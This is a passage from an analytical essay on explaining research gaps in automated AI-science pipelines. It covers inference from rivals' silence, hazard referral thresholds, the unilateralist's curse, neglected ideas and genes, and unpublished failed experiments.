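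The rival's silence therefore makes the risky line less likely to be sound. Suppose a firm thinks the line is as likely to be sound as not, and that its rival has had a 50% chance of reaching an outcome by now. A sound line would have produced a patent half the time, but a dead end never would. If no patent has appeared, the chance that the line is sound falls to one in three.

Akcigit and Liu show that this inference can lead a firm to abandon a line of research that would have succeeded. When this happens, the less productive firm always switches first, and it would not happen if both firms shared what they knew. A pipeline that discounts an idea because others have published nothing on it risks the same mistake. The risk would grow if many pipelines used the discount, since each would avoid an idea partly because the others had. The lack of publications would then carry less information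 about the idea, but the formula would still treat it as independent evidence.

Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments from firms and pay them for revealing dead ends. With such disclosures, a pipeline could look up a failure instead of guessing from a lack of papers that an idea failed.

### Why hazard needs a separate threshold

In the field of twenty groups, the idea has a 21% chance of being dangerous or forbidden and still scores 3.7 points. It would outrank an idea with a raw novelty of 3.5 that is certainly safe and unexplored because of neglect, so a pipeline that funds its highest-scoring ideas would choose the riskier one.

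When the reward is averaged across possible cases, a weight of zero removes it only in the cases where the idea turns out to be hazardous, so the idea can still earn a reward from the others. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a wasted experiment, but much less so when one bad outcome could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

A negative weight for hazard would help only partly. With a weight of −5, the score falls to −2.0 in the field of twenty groups but is still 3.1 in the field of two. The formula would also multiply the penalty by raw novelty, though there is no reason for harm to scale with novelty in this way. An idea with a novelty of 3 would lose a third as many points as an equally dangerous idea with a novelty of 9.

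A better design takes the decision about danger out of the average. If the combined probability of hazard and prohibition exceeds a threshold, the pipeline refers the idea to a person, whatever its score. The relative costs of the two possible errors can set the threshold:

referral threshold = cost of one review / expected cost of missing one dangerous or forbidden project

If missing such a project is 200 times as bad as doing a review, and reviewers reliably catch the ones they see, an idea is worth referring when its probability of being such a project exceeds 0.5%. Both versions of the example are far above that threshold, and so is the starting estimate of 10%. Using the same starting estimate for all ideas would therefore send them all to a reviewer. A harmless question about the order of training sentences needs a much lower starting estimate than an experiment on a virus.

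Silence contributes little to this decision. The obstacles had a combined prior probability of 0.40, so silence can multiply the probability of hazard by at most 2.5 (1 / 0.40), however many groups there are. Most of the warning has to come from the subject area and direct evidence of danger, which is another reason to screen by subject rather than rely on the system's own account.

### The unilateralist's curse

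A threshold still depends on somebody's estimate of the danger, and estimates vary. Bostrom and colleagues show why this is a particular problem when any one of several actors can go ahead alone. They call it the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N actors all want to do what is best for everyone. Each forms an estimate of an act's value, equal to the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the act is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, then:

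chance that at least one actor goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. The most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the more estimates there are, the further the most optimistic one tends to be from the truth. The same happens at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

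The calculation is the same as for silence, except that p is now the chance of a mistake rather than an attempt. When researchers have considered an experiment and avoided it as too dangerous, a pipeline that judges it safe may simply have made the most optimistic error. Repeated judgments increase the risk. If a developer asks a judge model five times whether a dangerous idea is safe and accepts any favourable answer, the idea passes 41% of the time, assuming each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

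Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy:

- **Sharing information.** The actors pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides. A pipeline's developer could ask researchers in the field why they held back. This takes time, may not produce agreement and can itself be dangerous if the information is what people should not spread.
- **Raising the bar.** Each actor assumes that its own estimate is the most optimistic one and demands a larger apparent benefit before acting. In a version of the model where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, whereas a single actor should go ahead on any positive estimate.
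- **Deferring on the decision.** Actors keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If no vote is possible, each can act only if it expects that a majority would approve.

In their five-actor simulations, majority voting did almost as well as actors who knew the true value. Even an arbitrary rule that let the tallest person able to act decide for everyone removed much of the loss, because the decision no longer fell automatically to the most optimistic person. For a pipeline, the most practical form of deference is probably referral to a body its developer does not control.

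The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If five assessors review a gap account, each independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound one, and one rejection is enough to block it, they will block 41% of sound accounts. A majority rule would reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, whereas a rule that lets one approval or one objection decide cannot reduce both.

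### Objections to deferring to others' inaction

One objection to deference is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and also that deference would apparently have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admits that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing.

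They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse usefully counteracted that deference. The 2013 draft adds that if such a bias towards conformity persists, removing the curse alone could make decisions worse. It also warns that rules encouraging coordination can strengthen groups that are already powerful.

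*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that conformity, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so a general rule of deference would slow progress further. It concludes that people who oppose an action should point to specific harms. One reader adds in a comment that if most people in a majority take their opinion from a single authority, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Counting silent laboratories separately could exaggerate the evidence in the same way.

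In the model, every actor has considered the act and judged it, but laboratories that never ran an experiment may never have thought of it. With twenty silent groups in the worked example, the probability that they held back because of danger is only 13%. Deferring to their inaction would therefore stop far more safe ideas than dangerous ones. A gap account that identifies the feared harm and shows that capable researchers discussed it would justify deference much better than silence does.

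Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of drug development are designed to detect such problems. He considers the curse most serious for small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, where later checks are weak or missing. His example is research that gives flu viruses new abilities, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. On this reasoning, a pipeline that proposes drug candidates for conventional trials could use a higher referral threshold than one that proposes changes to how a virus spreads.

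## Gaps that exist because nobody has looked

Neglect is the most favourable reason a system can give for a research gap, because it earns the full reward. It is also hard to document, because people leave no record of a question they never thought of, whereas a failed experiment may leave a report and a ban leaves a legal text.

The evidence therefore has to be indirect. The idea should be plausible, because implausibility alone would explain why nobody had pursued it. Few researchers should also have been in a position to think of it, which usually means that few knew about everything it combines.

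Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, describe how the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem. One body of research had linked the disorder to blood thickness, and another had reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Neither field was likely to connect the two findings because no scientist worked in both. Experiments later supported Swanson's proposal.

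A low count of papers is much weaker evidence of neglect. *Bridging AI and Science* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mapped 162,656 publications and compared how often AI methods appear in 390 clusters of scientific problems. It calls the clusters below the trend line, including asymmetric synthesis and evolutionary palaeontology, "under-explored" and describes them as potential opportunities. But a trend line always leaves some clusters below it, and the study does not test whether the cause is inattention, a shortage of data or a method that doesn't suit the problem.

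### Modelling which ideas researchers can reach

Sourati and Evans try to measure which scientists are in a position to think of which ideas. They build a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. A program then takes random walks through the network. It might start at ferroelectricity, a kind of reversible electric polarization, and pick a paper that mentions it. From that paper it picks an author or a material, then another paper involving that author or material, and so on. Each step imitates something a researcher might do, such as reading a paper or talking to a co-author. If two literatures share no scientists, the walks rarely cross from one to the other.

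These walks predict discoveries well. Using only papers published before 2001, the program chose 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties from about 100,000 compounds. On average, its predictions were twice as precise as those of a program that used only the text of the papers. Within a year, 36–38% of the COVID-19 treatments it suggested entered clinical trials, compared with 10% of those suggested by the text-only program.

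The most direct result on neglect comes from Sourati and Evans, who measured the overlap between researchers who had recently written about a property and those who had written about a material. The greater the overlap, the sooner somebody discovered that the material had the property. This held for all three energy-related properties, for COVID-19 and for most of the 100 other diseases they examined. Apparently, a discovery can be delayed for a long time because few people know about both the material and the property. But the finding is a correlation, and a material that few specialists have handled may also be harder to work with.

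They then reversed the method to look for plausible ideas that researchers were unlikely to reach. A setting called β runs from −1, which favours the ideas closest to existing researchers, to 1, which favours the most distant. At 0, only plausibility counts, which the program estimates from how similarly the literature uses the names of the material and the property.

Most of the distant ideas had never been tested, so Sourati and Evans estimated their promise with calculations from physical theory or from maps of protein interactions. These estimates were available for about 45% of the properties. If researchers had avoided distant ideas because the ideas were poor, promise should have fallen as fast as the chance of publication. Instead, the chance of publication dropped sharply as β rose above zero, while average promise did not fall much until β was close to 0.4. The most consistently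 useful range of β was 0.2 to 0.3.

This is good evidence that some gaps exist because of where researchers happen to be. It is weaker evidence about any one gap, because a compound can look excellent in a calculation and still be toxic or impossible to make. Sourati and Evans also leave "negative knowledge", their term for claims that researchers already know to be false, to future work. Without it, the program may propose an idea that specialists discarded years ago.

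### Separate scores for coherence and availability

Artiles and colleagues adapt this approach to generating ideas about language models. Their system, Alien, needs a vocabulary of ideas to combine. A language model summarizes the methods in each of the 16,068 papers and breaks the summary into short statements that make sense on their own. Software then groups statements that express the same idea, producing the 273 concepts mentioned earlier, which Artiles and colleagues call "idea atoms". The average paper contains 3.38 of them.

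A coherence model estimates whether a set of atoms could belong in one paper. It is a small network, trained from scratch to predict the next atom in a paper from the ones already listed. For a set of n atoms:

coherence = (1 / n) × sum over atoms of log(probability of the atom given the ones before it)

Sets of atoms that resemble real papers score highest for coherence, followed by random sets, then sets whose atoms have never appeared together. Coherence here measures how closely a set resembles published work, not whether the idea would succeed.

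Availability was harder to model because random walks work poorly in this field. Machine-learning researchers publish on so many subjects that almost any combination of atoms looks reachable. A walk starting from papers that contain a given atom can typically reach 55% of the vocabulary in one step and all of it in two. One author had used 145 of the 273 atoms.

Artiles and colleagues train a second model instead. They list every atom an author has used, hide between two and four of them, and train the model to recognize which author the hidden atoms belong to. It learns which ideas tend to occur together in one person's work. To score a new combination, the model compares it with 39,791 authors:

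availability = median of the ten highest similarities between the combination and an author

Taking the median prevents one unusually wide-ranging author from making a combination look available when no wider group is near it. Unavailability is the same number with its sign reversed. The system then ranks combinations by:

ranking score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Both quantities are standardized, so each is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Here β runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one combination has a coherence of 2.0 and an unavailability of −0.5, while another has 0.8 and 1.5. The first scores higher at β = 0 (2.0 against 0.8), but the second scores slightly higher at β = 0.4 (1.08 against 1.00).

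Artiles and colleagues tested the availability model on 2,779 researchers it had never seen, all of whom first appeared in the collection in 2025. For each researcher, they chose three atoms that the researcher had used in different papers but never together. The model ranked a researcher's own combination above another researcher's about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. On papers the researchers had actually written, it succeeded only 55–56% of the time. The score therefore contains some information about what a researcher could think of, but not much about what that researcher will do next.

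### A back-test on papers from 2025

A back-test freezes a system's knowledge at a past date and compares its output with what happened afterwards. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published up to the end of 2024, which gave a smaller vocabulary of 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. They ranked these combinations and kept the top 10,000, or 0.875%. Papers from 2025 contained 2,424 combinations, of which 1,411 were strictly new, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection had contained all three atoms. The researchers checked how many of the 2,424 were in the top 10,000.

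| β | 2025 combinations recovered | Compared with chance | Strictly new ones recovered | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coherence only) | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 35.9 times chance mostly reflects repetition, because 733 of the 762 combinations that coherence alone recovered had already appeared in an earlier paper. The strictly new combinations are the ones relevant to a gap-provenance check, and the list recovered only 29 of those 1,411, or about 2%.

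Giving unavailability a weight of 0.4 raised that number to 40. The theory predicts an increase, but this one was only 11 combinations, and 0.4 was one of eleven weights that Artiles and colleagues tried. A second back-test on another year would show whether 0.4 performs best again.

*Judge Decoding*, a paper on speeding up language models that earned a talk at ICLR 2025, ranked 1,489th on coherence alone but first out of more than a million combinations at β = 0.5. Before 2025, its ingredients evidently fitted together and few researchers worked close to all of them, as one would expect of a neglected idea. However, a handful of successes picked out afterwards is weak evidence about the thousands of other combinations on the list.

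The back-test also counts an idea as a success only if somebody published it within a year, but a truly unavailable idea is one that nobody is about to publish. Recovering nothing at β = 0.9 is therefore what one would expect whether the system had found deeply neglected ideas or nonsense. Artiles and colleagues describe the test as an early proxy and say that unavailable directions may need to be evaluated over a longer period.

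This matters because the researchers generate Alien's ideas at β = 0.7, a setting that recovered only 10 of the 2,424 combinations, about half as many as chance. They chose that setting in a separate comparison, using a judge model's ratings of originality and coherence. Ideas at that setting averaged 3.44 for coherence on a five-level scale, while random combinations averaged 3.32. Human raters, who scored only ten ideas per method, gave Alien's ideas 4.03 for overall quality, the same as ideas from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a little above the 3.75 for random combinations. The evidence that Alien finds ideas that are both unavailable and good is therefore weak. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work, which develops commercial tools for finding research ideas.

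### Why low availability does not prove neglect

The availability score is based on publications, which leave out much of what researchers know. Artiles and colleagues list failed attempts, private reading, tacit knowledge and unpublished projects among the omissions. The model may therefore fail to distinguish a combination that researchers tried and abandoned from one that nobody considered. The score also covers only the authors in the collection, so an idea that seems out of reach for language-model researchers may be familiar to statisticians.

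Their own counts show how often the missing information could matter. For 79% of all possible three-atom combinations, no paper contains all three atoms, but at least one author has used all three across separate papers. Such an author knew all three atoms but may never have considered combining them, or may have considered it and decided against it. The publication record is the same in both cases. For another 20% of combinations, no author in the collection had used all three atoms.

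In the previous section's worked example, silence from twenty groups lowered the probability of neglect from 0.60 to 0.15 and the score from 6.5 to 3.7. If, according to an availability model, those groups had almost no chance of trying the idea, their silence is not evidence against neglect, and the figures return to 0.60 and 6.5.

When availability is low, the absence of published work is not evidence for or against neglect. To raise the probability of neglect above its starting point, an explanation of the gap needs evidence that is more likely under neglect than under the alternatives, such as proof that the work is feasible or a promising lead that nobody followed up.

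### What ignored genes reveal about neglect

Human genes are a good place to look for that kind of evidence. Biologists have a nearly complete list of them, so they can count the little-studied ones without having to imagine which topics are missing. They can also measure a gene's importance without relying on how many papers discuss it.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene to predict the number of publications about it. Fifteen features provided nearly all the predictive power, giving a rank correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual numbers. They include how abundant the gene's products are in various tissues, how long the gene is and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Earlier work had suggested that all fifteen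 affect how easily researchers can study a gene with traditional methods.

History explains much of the rest. The genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 make up 16% of the total, but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Adding the number of publications on related genes in other species to the model raised the correlation to 0.87. Researchers have mostly kept studying the genes that were easy to study early on, or whose relatives were easy to study in mice and flies.

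The most-studied genes receive about thirteen times as much attention as the least-studied ones, but they are only about three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in genome-wide studies. Importance therefore doesn't justify the imbalance. Twenty-seven percent of genes had never been studied in a full publication, yet for 83% of those, public databases already held data that could help a laboratory plan an experiment.

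One example is the gene C1orf106, which has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, and turned up unusually often in experiments that compare gene activity. Nobody followed up these leads until shortly before 2018, when targeted experiments showed that the gene helps stabilize the junctions between cells in tissue linings. A gap account written before then could have cited the genetic association, the existing data and the absence of follow-up. An assessor can look up each of these, and together they make a much stronger case than a low count of papers.

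*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) traces where such genes drop out, using experiments that measure thousands of genes at once and report the ones that respond, known as hits. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits in at least one experiment. As a group, these genes had previously been studied about as much as genes in general. The studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, which were far better studied than the rest.

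An abstract cannot list thousands of genes, so most hits had to go unmentioned. But the selection favoured familiar genes, even when Richardson and colleagues counted only one randomly chosen gene per abstract. Later papers that cited these studies also mostly kept to well-known genes. Little-studied genes therefore drop out after an experiment flags them and before researchers write up the results.

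The neglected genes were in those studies' data, so researchers could have noticed them. Of 45 factors that earlier researchers had proposed as explanations for the neglect, 33 were associated with which hits researchers chose to name. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a widely used catalogue offered a ready-made piece of DNA for working with the gene. Richardson and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects existing interest, since laboratories make such materials for the genes they already study.

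Researchers today have little reason to avoid less-studied genes for fear that their papers will be ignored. Since 2001, papers on these genes have tended to collect more citations than others, although Richardson and colleagues found no such advantage for large-scale experiments. Career risk may still matter. Stoeger and colleagues warn that junior scientists who take up a little-known gene could hurt their careers, and they found that even American grants meant for exploratory research concentrate on genes that are already well studied.

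COVID-19 provided a natural check because the disease was too new for researchers to have a history of failed attempts. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that researchers still ignored genes flagged by genome-wide data unless those genes were already well studied. The analysis came early in the pandemic, and the paper acknowledges that projects on the ignored genes might already have been under way.

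Even in this well-documented field, it is hard to distinguish genes that were neglected from genes that were difficult to study. According to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026), understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active at lower levels in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. A gene may have been difficult to study in 1985 but only unfashionable by 2015. An accurate explanation of the gap would give both reasons, with dates, and name the tool or dataset that removed the original obstacle.

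### The objection that the check penalizes neglected ideas

Data on C1orf106 already existed, but many neglected ideas have no such record, which raises a serious objection to the whole proposal. The more a field has ignored a topic, the less anyone will have written about why, so a rule that reduces the reward when there is little evidence would penalize the most neglected ideas most.

Suppose the check halves the reward when the explanation for a gap is weakly supported. An idea with a raw novelty of 9 that had occurred to nobody would score 4.5. It would rank below a more conventional idea with a novelty of 5 and a well-documented history of neglect, which would keep its full score.

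Evaluators already seem to be hard on such ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 accomplished researchers, who scored the proposals' likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

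The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop, and among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score. The estimate comes from the 689 pairs of proposal and evaluator with enough background information. Evaluators also scored proposals closest to their own expertise roughly one point lower than the most distant ones, so the specialists best able to assess an explanation of why a gap exists may also be the harshest.

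The result is less damaging than it looks, because Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random but not novelty. They concede that highly novel work may have poorer prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be partly correct. A study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, points the other way. Its human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was not. If the same is true of newer judge models, they could not be relied on to make allowances for unusual ideas when assessing gap accounts.

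The best reply is that the check can require evidence that can be gathered for a neglected idea, rather than proof that nobody had the idea. This evidence would include signs that the idea is plausible, an estimate of how many researchers were in a position to think of it, and a record of searches that found no failed attempts, warnings or rules against it. Those searches are easy to pass if the topic has been ignored. The assessor would reduce the reward only if there were signs of an obstacle or the search was too narrow to find one.

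An explanation might even offset the bias that Boudreau and colleagues found. They suggest giving evaluators objective statistics on a proposal's novelty and coaching them on the limits of their own judgment. An evaluator may suspect that others rejected a strange proposal for good reason, and an explanation of the gap could likewise help by showing that only a few people had ever worked on both of the subjects the proposal joins. Nobody appears to have tested whether this changes scores.

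Some ideas will have no existing data, no unfollowed lead and no availability model for their field. The reply does not help them, and any discount for weak evidence will lower their scores. A developer could limit the effect by reserving part of the experiment budget for highly novel ideas that pass a separate screen for danger and get the answer "cannot tell" on why the gap exists. Those experiments would also begin to show how often an unexplained gap is worth filling.

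## Gaps that exist because the work is hard or has failed

A gap with no visible explanation may have defeated everyone who tried to fill it. Difficulty covers three situations, and each leaves different evidence.

| Situation | Typical evidence | What would justify a new attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tried and failed | A null result, a registry entry, a laboratory notebook | A change in whatever caused the failure |
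| Researchers judged the work infeasible without trying it | A cost estimate, a rejected grant application | Lower costs, more data or a cheaper design |
| Somebody proved that known methods cannot succeed | A published theorem | A method to which the theorem does not apply |

Proofs are easy to find because mathematicians get credit for publishing them. Most failed attempts seem to leave no public record, even though somebody did the work and saw the result.

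### Most failed attempts leave no paper

Counting unpublished failures requires a complete list of the studies that were run. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the archive of TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. TESS selects proposals through competitive peer review, and its archive lists every experiment, published or not. Franco and her co-authors searched for papers from the experiments of 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies they could not trace. They analysed 221 of the 249 experiments, leaving out seven that appeared in book chapters and 21 whose result or fate they could not establish.

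| Result | No write-up | Unpublished manuscript | Journal article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) | 82 |
| Strong | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) | 91 |

Most null results disappeared because researchers gave up on them before writing a paper. Journals were a smaller obstacle. Among the papers that were written, 10 of 17 with null results and 56 of 87 with strong results were published, a difference that was not statistically significant. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed that such a result had no chance of publication, and nine had given other projects priority.

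Reviewers had approved the proposals for these experiments, and the programme required samples large enough to detect the expected effects. Franco and colleagues think the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, because authors who have worked hard to obtain data should be especially keen to publish. That is plausible, but the figures come from one kind of social science study and rely on authors' descriptions of their own results.

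They also weaken the evidence for neglect that comes from searching for failed attempts and finding none. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to nobody having tried an idea and to one team having tried it and gotten a null result. If 21% of null results reach a journal, a perfect search of the journals that finds nothing lowers the probability of the failed attempt only from 50% to 44%.

The search is more informative when several teams have failed. If three teams failed independently, the chance that at least one published is 50%, and with five teams it is 69%. Real teams are less independent, because a field that regards null results as unpublishable discourages all of them from publishing.

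Machine learning, where The AI Scientist works, has a similar problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak versions of the traditional methods. This literature would give a pipeline little evidence that someone had already tried an unreported variant without success.

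### Old failures that return as new ideas

Sometimes the failure is in print and the pipeline misses it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI scientist systems will make this mistake at scale because they learn from a literature that favours positive findings. To measure the distortion, Chauhan defines a "null result gap":

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

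For psychology, the calculation is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies and found that about 36% replicated. Chauhan assumes the 0.92, introducing it with an "if" and citing no source. Lee cites a comparison that gives it some support, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which journals commit to publishing a study whatever it finds. Using 96% would raise the gap to 0.60. Chauhan also estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude figures.

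The name "null result gap" is misleading because both shares in the measure cover only published hypotheses. A field that published 100 hypotheses, all true, and abandoned 900 others without writing them up would have a null result gap of zero, even though 90% of its attempts would be missing from the record. Chauhan's measure shows how far to trust published claims, but Franco and colleagues' figures are more directly relevant to why a gap is open.

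One of Chauhan's four failure modes is "confident rediscovery", in which a system presents an already falsified idea as a promising new direction. The example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many experiments and review articles supported it until 2016, when a large preregistered study across several laboratories found little evidence of the effect. Chauhan imagines a pipeline that looks for ways to improve self-control and retrieves only the earlier papers. It could propose "AI-optimised ego-depletion interventions", and an automated judge could reward the proposal for its novelty and its many citations, all of them genuine.

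The example is a thought experiment, and Chauhan did not run a pipeline to see whether it made the mistake. A gap-provenance check should work well in this case. A system that has to explain why nobody has tested these interventions would need to search for failures as well as support, and a query such as "ego depletion replication" would find the 2016 study. The separate query matters because a search phrased around a hypothesis tends to match the abstracts that support it, as Chauhan points out. But no query could find the 31 null results that researchers never wrote up.

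Chauhan then estimates how much a pipeline magnifies the bias, multiplying three factors (1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for text generation and 1.2 for automated evaluation) to get an "amplification index" of about 2.18. The factors are assumptions loosely based on related research, and Chauhan calls them "first-order estimates, not direct measurements". Each factor must also be at least 1 by definition, so the index could not show a reduction in bias, even if a pipeline achieved one by, for instance, searching for failed replications.

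The paper uses the index's symbol first for the product of the three factors, 2.18, and then for that product multiplied by the psychology gap of 0.56, which gives 1.22. The two numbers are not comparable, and neither is suitable for a discount formula. The qualitative argument is sounder. It holds that if each stage favours positive findings, the biases will add up unless the pipeline is designed to look for failures.

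### What language models leave out

A system could partly make up for missing records by predicting that an idea probably won't work. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether models do this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and extracted the puzzle each one addressed. Twenty-six language models then proposed answers without seeing the preprints' hypotheses.

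The researchers sent each author five of the models' hypotheses for that author's paper. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 took part and gave 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

Every model, including a research agent that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses (that an expected effect is absent) far less often than the human authors did. This result does not directly show how well a model would explain a gap, but a system that seldom considers that an effect might be absent is unlikely to suggest this as the reason nobody has published one.

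The models were also poor judges of feasibility, defined here as how easily someone could design a concrete experiment to test the idea. Asked which of two hypotheses was more feasible, three judge models agreed with the scientists 56–59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People disagree about such comparisons too. Bao and colleagues found that pairs of conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two submissions was better. Still, the models' results give reason to doubt that a model could, unaided, write a good version of the tractability critique that Artiles and colleagues suggest.

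The scientists' preferences suggest another reason ideas go untested. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point more probable than usual, willingness to pursue it rose by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. Ideas that experts consider unlikely may therefore go untested for years without any failed experiments. An accurate account of such a gap would attribute it to expert doubt rather than to failure.

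Bao and colleagues argue that knowledge of what fails accumulates in abandoned notebooks, rejected grants and "the tacit kill lists circulated in laboratories", and that none of it enters the models' training data. This is their interpretation, since the questionnaire covered hypotheses and not laboratory records, but it fits the TESS figures and would explain why web access did not solve the problem. Better reasoning cannot recover unrecorded failures, although newer models may propose null hypotheses more often than these, which date from 2025 or earlier.

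Papers may also be reporting null results less often. Among 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025, the share without any null statement rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. The timing alone does not prove that language models caused the rise.

Researchers can sometimes supply information that is missing from the literature. Franco and colleagues learned what had happened to many of their missing studies by writing to the researchers. A pipeline's developer could do the same before an expensive experiment, but this would be impractical for every idea that a system generates during training.

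### Evidence that supports a claim of difficulty

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, has unusually strong evidence that some of its open questions are hard. Its most famous open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers with access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers one kind of question. They constructed one oracle with which the answer to P versus NP is yes and another with which it is no. An argument that works the same way with every oracle would give the same answer in both cases, so no such argument can settle the original question.

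Results like this are known as barrier theorems. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved another, which rules out a broad family of arguments about circuits if certain strong pseudorandom generators exist. An assessor can check such a theorem line by line. It identifies methods that will not work, but does not show that the question is unanswerable. Around 1990, researchers proved that the complexity classes IP and PSPACE are equal, using a technique that the 1975 barrier does not cover. A system proposing work on P versus NP should therefore explain how its method avoids the known barriers. The fame of an open problem is much weaker evidence of difficulty, since several problems posed by Paul Erdős turned out to have solutions already in print.

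Outside mathematics, a claim that a study is infeasible is easiest to check when it includes a calculation. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a study needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. An explanation of the gap that includes this calculation shows why small hospitals have not done the study and what would make it feasible, such as access to a national database of health records.

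Trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov are the closest thing to a public record of failed attempts. Researchers enter a trial's design before they have results, so there is a record of the attempt even if no paper follows. When a trial ends early, the entry includes a short statement of the reason. The reason matters when explaining a gap, because a trial that stopped for lack of money provides no evidence about whether the treatment works. But sponsors write these statements themselves, and many fields have no comparable registry.

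Laboratory notebooks can be even more informative because they record the conditions under which a reaction failed. A bare statement that "it did not work" could discourage attempts that would succeed at a different temperature. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Paul Raccuglia and colleagues recorded the conditions of reactions from old notebooks, including many unpublished failures, and trained a program on them to predict which conditions would produce crystals of a certain class of materials. In tests with new ingredients, its recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that followed chemists' intuition. Lee cites a 2025 study in which failed reactions also improved a language model's predictions of chemical outcomes.

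A failed experiment is good evidence against an idea only if the experiment was sound. Lee separates flawed experiments from sound ones that found no effect, with an ambiguous category for cases where nobody can tell which happened. Whether a null result is good evidence depends largely on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect if the effect exists. Suppose an idea starts with a 50% chance of being right, and a study has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the study has 90% power and finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls to about 10%. With 20% power, it falls only to about 46%.

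A gap account that cites a failed study should therefore include the study's method, its sample size or power, and the smallest effect it could have detected. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) similarly asks that published negative results include a clearly stated hypothesis, controlled conditions, an examination of other explanations and, where possible, the code and the failed cases.

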